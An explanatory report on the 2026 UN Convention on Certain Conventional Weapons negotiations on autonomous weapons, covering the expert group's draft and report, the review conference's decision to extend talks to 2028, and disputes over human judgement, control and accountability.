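States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Its expert group produced a draft in July 2026. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft required human judgement and control, called for predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable functioning, and prohibited using these weapons where their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. It did not ban weapons that target people, and the negotiators had dropped an earlier provision that limited autonomous weapons to targeting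 objects that are military by nature. The ICRC wanted both restrictions added.

The group adopted its report on 4 September. The report includes a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility, according to In den Bosch's summary in a transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria welcomed the agreement but complained that a few delegations had insisted on fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

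The report covers weapons based on what they can do, whatever their designers intended. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told the group that a weapon sent against a particular formation that personnel have identified differs from one that selects its own targets within a class. A drone with a casualty limit for any tank it finds, as in Zając's proposal, would therefore count as an autonomous weapon.

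The review conference in November 2026 did not agree to negotiate a treaty, although Austria, Brazil and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, according to Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Instead, it gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* reports the conference president as saying that states would decide at the end between a binding text, a non-binding one and a mixture. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and urged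 states to act on a call for negotiations that 163 of them had supported at the UN General Assembly a month earlier.

None of this requires a state to let a machine make a legal judgement. Whether existing law forbids it is a matter of interpretation, since the law, as the ICRC notes, does not explicitly refer to autonomous weapons. The ICRC reads the law as forbidding commanders to delegate deciding whether an attack is lawful, but allowing machines to carry out technical tasks. Turkey said that the words "control" and "human judgment" in the September report create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Russia would let each state choose its own forms of control.

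Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, welcomed the statement in a March 2026 negotiating draft that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. A government could accept that statement and still let a weapon run the proportionality test, as long as a person was accountable for the result. The statement does not settle whether that person must also have judged the attack.
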